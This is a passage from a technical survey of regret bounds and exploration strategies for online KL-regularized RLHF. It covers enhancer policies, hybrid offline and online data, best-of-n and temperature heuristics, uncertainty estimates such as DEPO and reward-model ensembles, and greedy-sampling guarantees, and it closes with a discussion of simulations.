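The set $\Pi_t$ is useful because, with high probability, it contains the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in every round. The proof is short. Fix a prompt $x$ and write $J_x$ and $\hat J_x$ for the true and estimated regularized values at that prompt. Since $\pi^*$ is optimal at every prompt,

$$0\le J_x(\pi^*)-J_x(\pi)=\big\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,\ \phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi)\big\rangle+\big[\hat J_x(\pi^*)-\hat J_x(\pi)\big].$$

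The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the confidence bound limit the first term to $\beta\|\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The second term equals $-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot|x)\|\pi(\cdot|x))$, because $\pi$ is the Gibbs policy for the estimated reward. Rearranging gives

$$\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)\le\beta\,\big\|\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

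Adding this up over the prompts in the batch gives exactly the condition for membership in $\Pi_t$. Chance enters only through the confidence bound.

The identity with the two KL divergences gives a slightly stronger bound, in which $\eta$ times the sum of the forward and reverse divergences between $\pi^*$ and $\pi$ at each prompt is at most the same uncertainty. The rule could therefore use a stricter constraint with both divergences on the left, and $\pi^*$ would still satisfy it.

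Now the enhancer can stand in for the optimal policy. The main policy's loss at a prompt is at most $\beta$ times the uncertainty between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The enhancer has the largest total uncertainty of any policy in $\Pi_t$, and $\pi^*$ is in $\Pi_t$. So, if $\pi^2$ is the enhancer,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big[J_{x_i}(\pi^*)-J_{x_i}(\pi)\big]\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big\|\phi(x_i,\pi^2)-\phi(x_i,\pi)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

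The learner can compute every quantity on the right except the unspecified constant in $\beta$. If the right side is small, the main policy is already good. If it is large, the batch will collect comparisons in directions that past data cover poorly, and $\Sigma$ will grow in those directions. By Jensen's inequality, the feature differences between sampled pairs are on average at least as uncertain as the difference between the two policies' average features, so sampling individual responses doesn't lose the information.

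The argument also works without a reward function. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses the same enhancer when the learner estimates only the probability that one response beats another. The estimated probability of beating the main policy replaces the estimated reward. The main policy is the best KL-penalized reply to itself under this estimate, so the same KL identity holds. The enhancer then maximizes uncertainty over a set of policies analogous to $\Pi_t$.

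### Regret with one comparison at a time

The cleanest result covers the case $m=1$, in which the learner refits after every comparison. Xiong and colleagues measure the main policy's regret,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t^1)\big],$$

and also an average regret, which replaces $J(\pi_t^1)$ with the mean of $J(\pi_t^1)$ and $J(\pi_t^2)$. With $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)}/\gamma$, they show that with high probability both are at most of order

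$$\sqrt{T\beta^2 d},$$

up to logarithms. Written out, this is $d\sqrt T/\gamma$, so the average gap per comparison falls like $1/\sqrt T$.

For the main policy, the proof sums the enhancer's uncertainties $u_t$ over the rounds. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $\sum_t u_t\le\sqrt{T\sum_t u_t^2}$, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of squares by order $d\log T$. The proof also replaces the covariance of the sampled pairs with its expected value, which loosens the bound on the squared uncertainty by a factor of 3.

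The bound on the average gap falls slowly. With ten features, $B=1$, $\delta=0.05$, a million comparisons and the other constants set to 1, $\beta$ is about 66 and the regret bound is about 209,000. The average gap per comparison is therefore at most 0.21, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. Halving that bound would take roughly four million comparisons.

The average regret needs one more step, because nothing so far prevents the enhancer from being terrible. Split the gap between the two policies in the same way as before:

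$$J(\pi_t^1)-J(\pi_t^2)=\mathbb E_x\big\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,\ \phi(x,\pi_t^1)-\phi(x,\pi_t^2)\big\rangle+\eta\,\mathbb E_xD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^2\|\pi_t^1).$$

The first term is at most $\beta$ times the uncertainty between the two policies, and the constraint in $\Pi_t$ gives the same bound on the second. The enhancer is therefore worse than the main policy by at most $2\beta$ times this uncertainty, which the regret proof already bounds.

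The bound on the main policy's regret doesn't need the KL constraint. If the enhancer instead maximized uncertainty over all the candidate policies, the bound would be unchanged, because the candidates include $\pi^*$. The constraint protects the quality of the second response, which matters if the people comparing responses are also users, as they may be when a company collects comparisons from a deployed product. It also makes the enhancer approach the optimal policy over time.

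The $\sqrt T$ rate has the weakness described earlier, because its proof does not use the negative KL term. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, keep the exploiting first policy and exploring second policy and claim regret that grows only logarithmically in $T$. They mainly study privacy, randomly flipping preference labels to protect the people who gave them, and the result without flips is a by-product. They measure a response's uncertainty by how much two candidate rewards can disagree about its value relative to the main policy's average response, given their disagreement on past comparisons. For a linear reward this is essentially $\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$.

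The logarithm comes from adding up squared uncertainties instead of the uncertainties themselves. In the linear notation, a bound of this kind has order $\beta^2d/\eta$, up to logarithms. It is smaller than $\sqrt{T\beta^2d}$ only when $T$ exceeds about $\beta^2d/\eta^2$, the point at which the average gap has fallen to $\eta$. With the numbers above and $\eta=0.1$, that threshold is between four and five million comparisons. A project the size of Llama 2, which used 1.4 million, would not reach it.

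### Pairing with a fixed policy

If the learner starts with a good offline dataset, Xiong and colleagues drop the uncertainty maximization. The second response then comes from a fixed policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the reference policy $\pi_0$. To see what the offline data must provide, add and subtract the features of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the loss:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\le\mathbb E_x\big\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\rangle+\mathbb E_x\big\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\phi(x,\pi_t)-\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\rangle .$$

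The second term is the error in the estimated reward difference between the main policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and every online comparison provides data on this difference. If the main policy has moved towards responses whose estimated reward is too high, people will tend to prefer the responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the next refit will lower the estimate. The elliptical potential lemma bounds this term as before.

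The first term is the error between the optimal policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the offline data have to cover this direction. Let $v=\mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$. The partial-coverage assumption is that, for some exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and some constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$,

$$(mT)^{1-\alpha}\,\|v\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}}\le C_{\mathrm{cov}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the covariance matrix of the offline comparisons and $mT$ is the number of online ones. In other words, the offline data's uncertainty about the one direction $v$ must be at most of order $(mT)^{\alpha-1}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means better coverage. The data need not cover other directions, which makes this much weaker than asking for coverage of the whole feature space.

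Xiong and colleagues work out $\alpha$ for a standard case, in which the offline comparisons test $v$ at a constant rate $c$, so that $\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}$ is at least $B^2I+c\,n_{\mathrm{off}}\,vv^\top$ for $n_{\mathrm{off}}$ offline comparisons. If $n_{\mathrm{off}}=(mT)^s$, then $\alpha$ is $1-s/2$ plus a correction that depends on the constants and shrinks like $1/\log(mT)$. With equal amounts of offline and online data, $s=1$ and $\alpha$ is about 1/2. Llama 2's 1.5 million offline and 1.4 million online comparisons give 0.498 before the correction. If Meta had started with only 1,200 offline comparisons, $\alpha$ would have been about 0.75. (Their calculation bounds the uncertainty by $\sqrt{d/(c\,n_{\mathrm{off}})}$. Since $vv^\top$ has rank one, the factor $d$ is unnecessary.)

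Under this assumption, some main policy in the run satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{t_0})\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2m}}+\beta\,(mT)^{\alpha-1}C_{\mathrm{cov}},$$

where $T$ is of order $d\log d$ and the bound also contains the usual negative KL term. The first part comes from the online comparisons and the second from the offline data. With $\alpha=1/2$, the second part falls like $1/\sqrt{mT}$. In the version with one comparison at a time, the regret is at most of order $\beta T^\alpha C_{\mathrm{cov}}+\sqrt{T\beta^2d}$. Both terms grow like $\sqrt T$ at $\alpha=1/2$, and the coverage term takes over when $\alpha$ is larger.

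Xiong and colleagues themselves ask why, if the offline data cover the right direction, one shouldn't learn from them alone. Their offline algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward, so that the policy avoids responses on which the data give little information. Its loss is at most $2\beta\|v\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}}$, which is already of the same order as the second part of the hybrid bound. Using online data as well only adds the first part to the bound.

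Xiong and colleagues respond that this bound doesn't account for any coverage from the online data. A sharper version of the theorem uses the covariance matrix of the offline and online comparisons together. Adding data can only enlarge that matrix, so the uncertainty about $v$ provably can't rise. They then argue that the main policy approaches $\pi^*$ during training, so online comparisons between its responses and those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ increasingly test the direction $v$ itself. They expect the uncertainty to become much smaller than under the offline data alone "for many average instances," but they don't prove how much smaller.

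The gain is larger when the offline data contains less information about $v$. In the ideal case where the main policy already equals $\pi^*$, each online comparison adds at least $vv^\top$ to the matrix on average. With 1.5 million offline comparisons at $c=0.01$, adding 1.4 million online ones lowers the bound on the uncertainty about $v$ from 0.0082 to 0.0008, nearly tenfold. With $c=1$, the bound falls by only about 28%. The expected benefit is therefore plausible when the offline responses come from much weaker models than the one in training, but otherwise modest.

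The theory does establish that the hybrid method has one advantage, which is that its main policy needs no uncertainty penalty. It can use the plain maximum-likelihood reward because the online comparisons directly reveal overestimated rewards. The offline algorithm needs the penalty, and therefore an uncertainty estimate that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network.

An experiment in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* casts some doubt on the fixed second policy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference policy. The win rates were close, at 92.5% and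 91.7%. They suggest that pairs containing a reference response were too easy to judge.

This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which a vote between very unequal responses carries little information. The theoretical uncertainty measure doesn't account for this because it depends only on the feature difference. The experiment is confounded, though, because the second version also used an older policy for its first response, and the method adds an exploration bonus to training that the hybrid algorithm lacks.

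### Checkpoints, temperature and best-of-n

In practice, developers have used much simpler second policies. Xiong and colleagues describe these as heuristic versions of the enhancer because their responses differ from the main policy's but stay fairly close to it.

One option is to compare responses from models at different points in the same training run, as Anthropic did in Bai et al. For example, if PPO runs for two passes over the data, one response could come from the model after the first pass and the other from the model after the second.

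Another is to change the sampling temperature, as Meta did for Llama 2. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely responses appear more often. In the three-response example with $\eta=0.1$, sampling the second response at temperature 2 lowers the probability of C from 98% to 86%. The two responses then differ in 15% of pairs instead of 4%. (A real model applies the temperature to each token separately, so the effect on whole responses is harder to predict.)

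The third method is best-of-$n$ sampling. For each prompt, the main policy generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the top scorer becomes the second response. This has a known limit on how far the resulting policy can move. Rank the main policy's responses by score, and let $U$ be the fraction of the policy's probability that lies on lower-scoring responses. For a single draw, $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, it has density $nu^{n-1}$. If no single response carries much probability, the KL divergence from the main policy is

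$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

In general this is an upper bound, and Xiong and colleagues note that the actual divergence is usually much smaller. The bound is 0.19 for $n=2$, 1.20 for $n=8$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. The enhancer's constraint uses the divergence in the same direction. With $\eta=0.1$ and $n=8$, the penalty for moving away from the main policy is therefore at most 0.12 per prompt.

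Best-of-$n$ controls the KL side of the constraint quite well, but it picks the response with the highest *estimated* reward, without regard to uncertainty. If the main policy's features follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, a pair made of one ordinary draw and a best-of-8 response adds 70% more to $\Sigma$ along the estimated weight vector $\hat\theta$ than a pair of ordinary draws, and the same amount in every other direction. The additional comparisons therefore mostly test whether responses that already look good are really better, which is useful against reward hacking but doesn't find good responses of a kind the reward model has undervalued.

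Checkpoints and temperature have a similar limitation. None of the three methods uses $\Sigma$, so a kind of response that people have compared 10,000 times is treated the same as one they have never compared. Computing the true enhancer would require fixed features, a value for $\beta$ and a search over policies for the largest uncertainty. This search is hard even for linear rewards, because it maximizes a norm over a curved set of policies. For neural networks, there is no closed formula for the uncertainty.

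### Estimating uncertainty for real models

Recent work has tried to restore an uncertainty estimate. DEPO, by Zhang and colleagues, stays closest to the linear theory. It averages the frozen reference model's last-layer activations over the tokens of a response, then randomly projects the average down to 512 dimensions to get the features. DEPO builds the same covariance matrix as the theory from these features and updates the matrix's inverse incrementally after each comparison.

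DEPO, however, draws both responses from the current policy and uses the uncertainty only in the training objective, inside a sigmoid term that raises the probability of sampled responses. This is meant to keep the policy from making responses with little data unlikely too early. DEPO also replaces the theoretical $\beta$ with a factor that keeps the typical bonus the same size in every round. The theoretical bonus would shrink as evidence accumulates, whereas this one only reflects how uncertain a pair is relative to others.

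The bonus is also tiny, about 0.02 for a pair of median uncertainty at the setting Zhang and colleagues chose. Since the bonus doesn't depend on the policy being trained, it can affect training only by changing the slope of the sigmoid, and 0.02 changes that slope by at most about 2%. So the gains over POPO, an earlier method with a similar exploration term but no uncertainty bonus, were small on general prompts. DEPO's win rates were 74.1% against 73.2% on prompts like those in training and 92.8% against 92.4% on a general benchmark, with reported errors of about half a point. The gain was larger on programming problems, where DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium ones against 15.0%. DEPO's comparisons also covered a somewhat wider range of feature directions, which is consistent with the intended mechanism.

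Zhang and colleagues also claim a better regret bound when the pairs cover every feature direction, meaning that $\mathbb E[zz^\top]\succeq\mu I$ in every round. The exploration part of the bound is then of order $\sqrt{dT/\mu}$ instead of the usual $d\sqrt T$. But they assume that $z$ has length at most 1, so the trace of $\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ is at most 1 and $\mu$ is at most $1/d$. The new expression is therefore at least $d\sqrt T$, so it doesn't improve on the usual one.

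*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, uses uncertainty to choose which pair of responses to compare. Its reward model has 100 small networks attached to a shared language-model backbone. Each network includes a fixed random component, so the networks disagree where the data don't determine the answer. The current policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt. Each network predicts the outcome of all 120 possible comparisons, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the networks.

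Unlike $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, this criterion accounts for the flat part of the sigmoid. If the networks' estimates of a reward difference range from −0.5 to 0.5, their predicted win probabilities range from 38% to 62%. If the estimates range from 3.5 to 4.5, the probabilities range only from 97% to 99%. The networks disagree equally about the reward difference in both cases, but the first pair is much more worth labeling.

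The algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. Part of the tenfold reduction comes from updating the models continuously, since the baseline gathered all its comparisons from the starting model. The choice of pair also accounts for part of the gain, because an online version that picked two of the sixteen responses at random did worse than the version guided by uncertainty. The headline 1,000-fold reduction is extrapolated from fitted curves to a million labels, but the experiments stopped at 200,000.

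The method still differs from the theoretical enhancer in two ways. First, the 100 networks train on top of a backbone that stays frozen while they learn, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about how to use the features, not about the features themselves, which is close to the linear model. Second, and more importantly, the algorithm can choose only among responses that the current policy has generated. If the policy has settled on the wrong kind of response, as in the example where C appeared in one pair in 226, the best pair out of sixteen samples will usually leave out the response that matters, whereas the theoretical enhancer would assign it a high probability.

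## Sampling from the current policy without an uncertainty bonus

An uncertainty bonus helps keep the learner from settling on the wrong response. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling doesn't need this bonus, because a Gibbs policy always keeps some randomness. The regret still grows only logarithmically with $T$, but its constant grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

### How far a Gibbs policy can move

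Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then every weight $e^{r(a)/\eta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\eta}$. The normalizer $Z$ is the average of these weights under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. Since $\pi_r(a)/\pi_0(a)=e^{r(a)/\eta}/Z$,

$$e^{-1/\eta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\;\le\;e^{1/\eta}$$

for every response and every reward function. Two Gibbs policies for different rewards can therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\eta}$ on any response.

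The optimal policy is a Gibbs policy, so it is at most $e^{1/\eta}$ times as likely to produce any given response as the reference policy is, and at most $e^{2/\eta}$ times as likely as the learner's current policy. Without the KL penalty, neither bound holds in general.

In the example with responses A, B and C, the Gibbs policy with $\eta=1$ doubles the probability of C, and the limit on this factor is 2.7. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is about 22,000 but the actual factor is 9.8. It can't exceed 10 because the reference policy picks C 10% of the time. The factor can get close to the limit only for responses that are very rare under the reference policy.

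In general, the exponent is the range of the rewards divided by $\eta$. If the best response to a prompt should beat the worst 99% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards must have a range of 4.6. At $\eta=1$, increasing the range from 1 to 4.6 raises the limit from 2.7 to 99.

### The algorithm

For each comparison, the learner draws the first response from its current Gibbs policy and the second from $\pi_0$. It then refits the reward and uses the Gibbs policy of the refitted reward as its next policy, keeping the original $\pi_0$ as the reference.

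Xiong and colleagues' hybrid algorithm also pairs the main policy with a fixed one, but it relies on offline data to cover the optimal policy. Here there are no offline data, and the bound on the probability ratio provides that coverage.

The choice of the second policy matters a lot when early labels mislead the learner. In the earlier example, where unlucky labels settle the main policy on B, only one pair in 226 includes C if both responses are drawn from that policy. If the second response is drawn from the reference instead, the learner compares B with C in about one round in ten. A hundred such comparisons, enough to measure the reward difference to within about 0.2, take about 1,000 rounds instead of more than 20,000.

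### Why the regret is logarithmic

The proof for the Bradley–Terry model starts from the earlier bound on the loss. That bound is $1/\eta$ times the average squared reward error under $\pi'$, the Gibbs policy of some reward between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. At a given prompt, the reward error is $e(a)=\hat r(a)-r^*(a)$.

Comparisons can't identify absolute rewards, so $e(a)$ may be large even if every predicted difference is right. Wu and colleagues get around this by subtracting from $\hat r$ its average error under $\pi_0$ at each prompt. This shifts all rewards for a prompt equally and so leaves the policy unchanged. The bound then involves only differences:

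$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{a^1\sim\pi',\,a^2\sim\pi_0}\big[(e(a^1)-e(a^2))^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{e^{2/\eta}}{\eta}\,\mathbb E_{a^1\sim\pi_t,\,a^2\sim\pi_0}\big[(e(a^1)-e(a^2))^2\big].$$

The second step replaces $\pi'$ with the learner's own policy $\pi_t$, and the limit on the ratio bounds how much this loosens the inequality. The pairs on the right-hand side then have the same distribution as the pair the learner will have labelled next, so the next comparison can reveal an error that hurts the policy.

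The rest resembles the enhancer's proof. The squared error on a pair is at most $\beta^2$ times its squared uncertainty, where $\beta^2$ is of order $\log(NT/\delta)$ and $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the largest total that the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, can reach over $T$ rounds. For linear rewards, the elliptical potential lemma bounds it by about $d$ times a logarithm. Adding up the rounds gives

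$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\;\le\;\frac{4e^{2/\eta+1}}{\eta}\;d_E\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

Wu and colleagues state the theorem with a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$, but their proof gives $e^{2/\eta}/\eta$, as above. (One step also bounds a squared difference of probabilities using the sigmoid's slope where it needs the slope squared. Correcting this multiplies the bound by $2e$, about 5.4, and doesn't change how it grows.)

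For linear rewards, a grid over the possible weights makes $\log N$ roughly $d$ times a logarithm, so the whole bound grows like $d^2\log^2T$.

### Preferences without a reward

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a general preference model, where the learner estimates only the probability $P(x,a^1,a^2)$ that one response beats another. In place of the regularized value there is a game between two policies. The first tries to win comparisons and the second tries to stop it, and each pays the KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. At the unique equilibrium both use the same policy:

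$$\pi^*(a|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|x)\,\exp\!\big(P^*(x,a,\pi^*)/\eta\big),$$

where $P^*(x,a,\pi^*)$ is the chance that $a$ beats a random response from $\pi^*$. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio limit holds here too.

A learned policy's loss is how far its value against its strongest opponent falls below the equilibrium value. The learner doesn't know the true preferences, so it doesn't know which opponent this is. Wu and colleagues fix the opponent and ask how much the learner could gain by playing the best response to it. The opponent's KL penalty then cancels, leaving a problem with one policy and an ordinary reward, the probability of beating that opponent.

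The learner can still go wrong because its estimated probabilities may be off and because it expected a different opponent. The second error substantially loosens the bound in the proof, and the final factor is of order $e^{3/\eta}/\eta+e^{9/\eta}/\eta^3$. The dependence on $T$ is again logarithmic, whereas earlier work using an enhancer implied $\sqrt T$ growth.

Wang and colleagues reduced this factor by writing the loss in terms of the KL divergence between the learned policy and its true best reply, then using the curvature of the penalty to bound that divergence by the squared prediction error. The remaining factor is $e^{1/\eta}/\eta$ times the eluder dimension. At $\eta=0.1$, the exponential part falls from $e^{90}$ to $e^{10}$.

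### Removing the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension can be very large for rich classes of reward functions, and Wang and colleagues show that greedy sampling can be analyzed without it. They first consider reward feedback, where the learner sees a noisy score for a single response instead of a comparison. Their argument has three steps.

First, the loss in round $t$ is at most $S_t/\eta$, where $S_t$ is the average squared reward error under the intermediate policy $\pi'$. Second, the current estimate must fit the past well. With high probability, its squared errors, averaged under each past policy $\pi_i$ and added up, come to at most $72\log(2NT^3/\delta)$. Since $\pi'$ is within a factor $e^{2/\eta}$ of every one of those $t-1$ policies,

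$$S_t\;\le\;\frac{72\,e^{2/\eta}}{t-1}\,\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$

Third, adding up $1/(t-1)$ over the rounds gives a logarithm, and the total regret is of order

$$\frac{e^{2/\eta}}{\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

The eluder dimension measures how often later inputs can surprise the learner. Here, every policy the learner will use resembles those it has already used, so later inputs resemble earlier ones and surprises are limited from the start.

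The Bradley–Terry bound has the same form. For the general preference model, the exponential factor is $e^{3/\eta}$. With linear rewards, the bound improves by only about a factor of $d$, because $\log N$ still depends on the number of features.

The averaging step also shows something less flattering to the loop. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy fitting works offline as well, without the uncertainty penalty that Xiong and colleagues' offline algorithm needs. If both responses in every pair come from $\pi_0$, a loss of at most $\epsilon$ takes

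$$\frac{6e^{2/\eta+1}}{\eta\,\epsilon}\,\log\frac N\delta$$

comparisons, collected in one batch. Their proof is even a little wasteful, because only the first response changes distribution, which costs one factor of $e^{1/\eta}$ and not two. So a developer who relied only on these guarantees could collect every comparison from the reference policy and skip the loop. The proofs establish that adapting to the current estimate does limited harm, but they don't capture any benefit from it.

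### When a bonus is better

An optimistic algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and samples from the Gibbs policy of the inflated reward. Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with such a method, whose regret is of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{d_E}{\eta},\ \sqrt{d_E\,T}\Big\}$$

up to logarithms, for reward feedback and for both kinds of preference feedback. There is no exponential. With reward or Bradley–Terry feedback, greedy sampling has the smaller bound when $e^{2/\eta}\log T$ is below about $d_E$, and the optimistic method has the smaller bound otherwise.

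For linear rewards, $d_E$ also contains a factor of $\log T$, so greedy sampling has the better bound roughly when $e^{2/\eta}$ is less than the number of features $d$. Ignoring constants, this requires $\eta$ above 0.87 with ten features and above 0.32 with the 512 features that DEPO uses. With $\eta=0.1$, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, $d$ would have to exceed about 485 million.

How well could any algorithm do? Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, answer this for the simplest case, with one prompt, $K$ possible responses and noisy scores as feedback. They find two regimes:

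- If $\eta$ is above $\sqrt{K/T}$, an optimistic algorithm has regret of order $(K/\eta)\log^2T$, and every algorithm has regret of at least order $(K/\eta)\log(T\eta^2/K)$ on some problem.
- If $\eta$ is below $\sqrt{K/T}$, both limits are of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms, just as in a bandit problem with no penalty.

The upper bound in the first regime comes from the same squared-error bound. The squared error for a response tried $n$ times is about $1/n$, and summing this over the trials of all $K$ responses gives $K\log T$. For the lower bound, Ji and colleagues make half of the responses uncertain at once, each slightly better or slightly worse than average, so that the small losses add up. The usual hard bandit problem, which hides one good response among $K$, is too easy here because a strong penalty keeps every sensible policy close to the reference. The reference in this construction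 picks each response equally often, so a mistake about one response affects only $1/K$ of the samples.

For $K=4$, $\eta=0.1$ and $T=10^6$ rounds, the first lower bound, with its constant set to 1, is about 310, while $\sqrt{KT}$ is 2,000. No bound in either regime is exponential in $1/\eta$.

### Is the exponential factor real?

Wang and colleagues' bound for reward feedback has explicit constants, so we can calculate when it becomes informative. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in a single round is at most 2, so a regret bound above $2T$ is vacuous. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds after which their bound falls below $2T$, for 1,000 candidate rewards and $\delta=0.05$.

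| η | exp(1/η) | exp(2/η) | Rounds before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 3.5 million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 22,000 | 7.4 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 485 million | 700 trillion |

At $\eta=0.1$, that is about 500 million times as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2, so the guarantee has no practical use, even if the constant of 72 could be removed.

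Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential dependence is fundamental. The lower bounds of Ji and colleagues don't settle this, because they apply to the best possible algorithm, and greedy sampling may be worse. But a small example shows that part of the exponential factor is unavoidable with greedy sampling.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and there are two candidate reward functions. Both give B a reward of 0. The true one gives A a reward of 1, and the other gives it 0. The reference policy picks A with probability $e^{-1/\eta}$, so the optimal policy picks it about half the time. Until A appears in a comparison, the two candidates fit the data equally well. If the fit returns the wrong one, the Gibbs policy equals the reference policy and A stays rare. At $\eta=0.1$ the learner then waits about 11,000 rounds on average to see A once and loses 0.069 per round,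 or about 760 in total. An optimistic learner would assume that A has a reward of 1 and pick it about half the time from the first round.

The theorems cover every way of breaking ties, so their bounds must be at least this large, and this quantity grows like $\eta e^{1/\eta}$. This accounts for one of the two factors of $e^{1/\eta}$ in the Bradley–Terry bound. The other could be an artefact of the proof, since it comes from a worst case in which the learner is badly wrong about responses it samples constantly.

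The example requires a valuable response that the reference policy produces about once in 22,000 samples. If the reference policy produces every useful kind of response at least 1% of the time, each kind appears in at least 1% of pairs, however weak the penalty, because the second response always comes from $\pi_0$. Whether the problem matters for language models therefore depends on whether the starting model ever gives the responses people would prefer. A model fine-tuned on good example answers often will, but a developer might hope exploration would find a much better way of answering that the model rarely uses.

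The two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues samples first from the reference policy and then from a fitted policy. It needs on the order of $(C^2/\eta^2+1/(\eta\epsilon))\log N$ samples. This bound has no exponential factor, but the coverage constant $C$ can be arbitrarily large.

### What the simulations tested

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on small synthetic problems. Prompts were random vectors of five numbers, there were six fixed responses, and the reward was linear in 25 unknown weights. For the Bradley–Terry model, the optimistic learner added $\beta\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(\pi_0)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ to the estimated reward, where $\phi(\pi_0)$ is the average feature vector under the reference policy and $\beta$ was 0.3 or 0.5. Over five repetitions with $\eta=1$, all the regret curves had a similar shape, and the greedy learner's regret was slightly higher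 in the long run.

The enhancer was too hard to compute for the general preference model, so Wu and colleagues replaced it with a tournament among responses from the current policy. The results were again similar. In further runs, greedy sampling also converged with $\eta$ at 0.5 and 0.33.

Exploration is easy in these settings, because with six responses and $\eta=1$ even a badly mistaken policy keeps trying all of them. The rewards may also have been larger than the theory allows, since a product of this form with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages about 3 unless the code rescales it. The effective penalty would then be weaker than the nominal one, which if anything strengthens the case for greedy sampling.

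Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off by varying $\eta$ from 2 down to 0.0005. The problem had only three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, and the learner received noisy scores rather than comparisons. Over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic method under strong and moderate penalties. As the penalty weakened further, the greedy learner sometimes kept choosing a poor response, and the optimistic method had lower regret.

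This matches the theory's ranking of the two methods, but the bounds probably understate how well greedy sampling performs. With nine prompt–response pairs, the bounds would favor greedy sampling only for $\eta$ above roughly 0.9, or two of the ten values tested. Optimistic methods use bonuses large enough for a worst-case proof, so they tend to explore more than necessary on easy problems.

Ji and colleagues simulated only the optimistic method, for a million rounds with four responses, and measured the worst regret across many reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew like $\sqrt T$. With $\eta$ between 0.002 and 0.2, regret growth slowed over time, and it slowed more under stronger penalties, as expected from the two regimes. None of these three simulations involved a language model.

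### A faster rate for a different objective

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, claims much faster learning from the same kind of greedy loop. The total regret stays bounded however long the loop runs, and offline the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. But this is a different regret. Kang takes the single response that the fitted reward ranks highest and measures how much true reward it loses:

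$$\mathbb E_x\big[r^*(x,a^*(x))-r^*(x,\hat a(x))\big],$$

where $a^*(x)$ is the best response and $\hat a(x)$ is the one with the highest estimated reward. Kang calls this temperature-zero regret. It contains no KL penalty, and it reaches zero as soon as the reward model gets the top response right, even if every other score is still slightly wrong. The regularized value $J$ reaches its maximum only when all the probabilities are right. The logarithmic bounds on $J$ and the bounded regret here are therefore compatible.

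The faster rate requires that, under every candidate reward function, each prompt has a unique best response that beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. A wrong choice then loses at least a certain amount of reward, and any candidate that makes wrong choices fits the data measurably worse than the true reward function. The probability that maximum likelihood selects such a candidate falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

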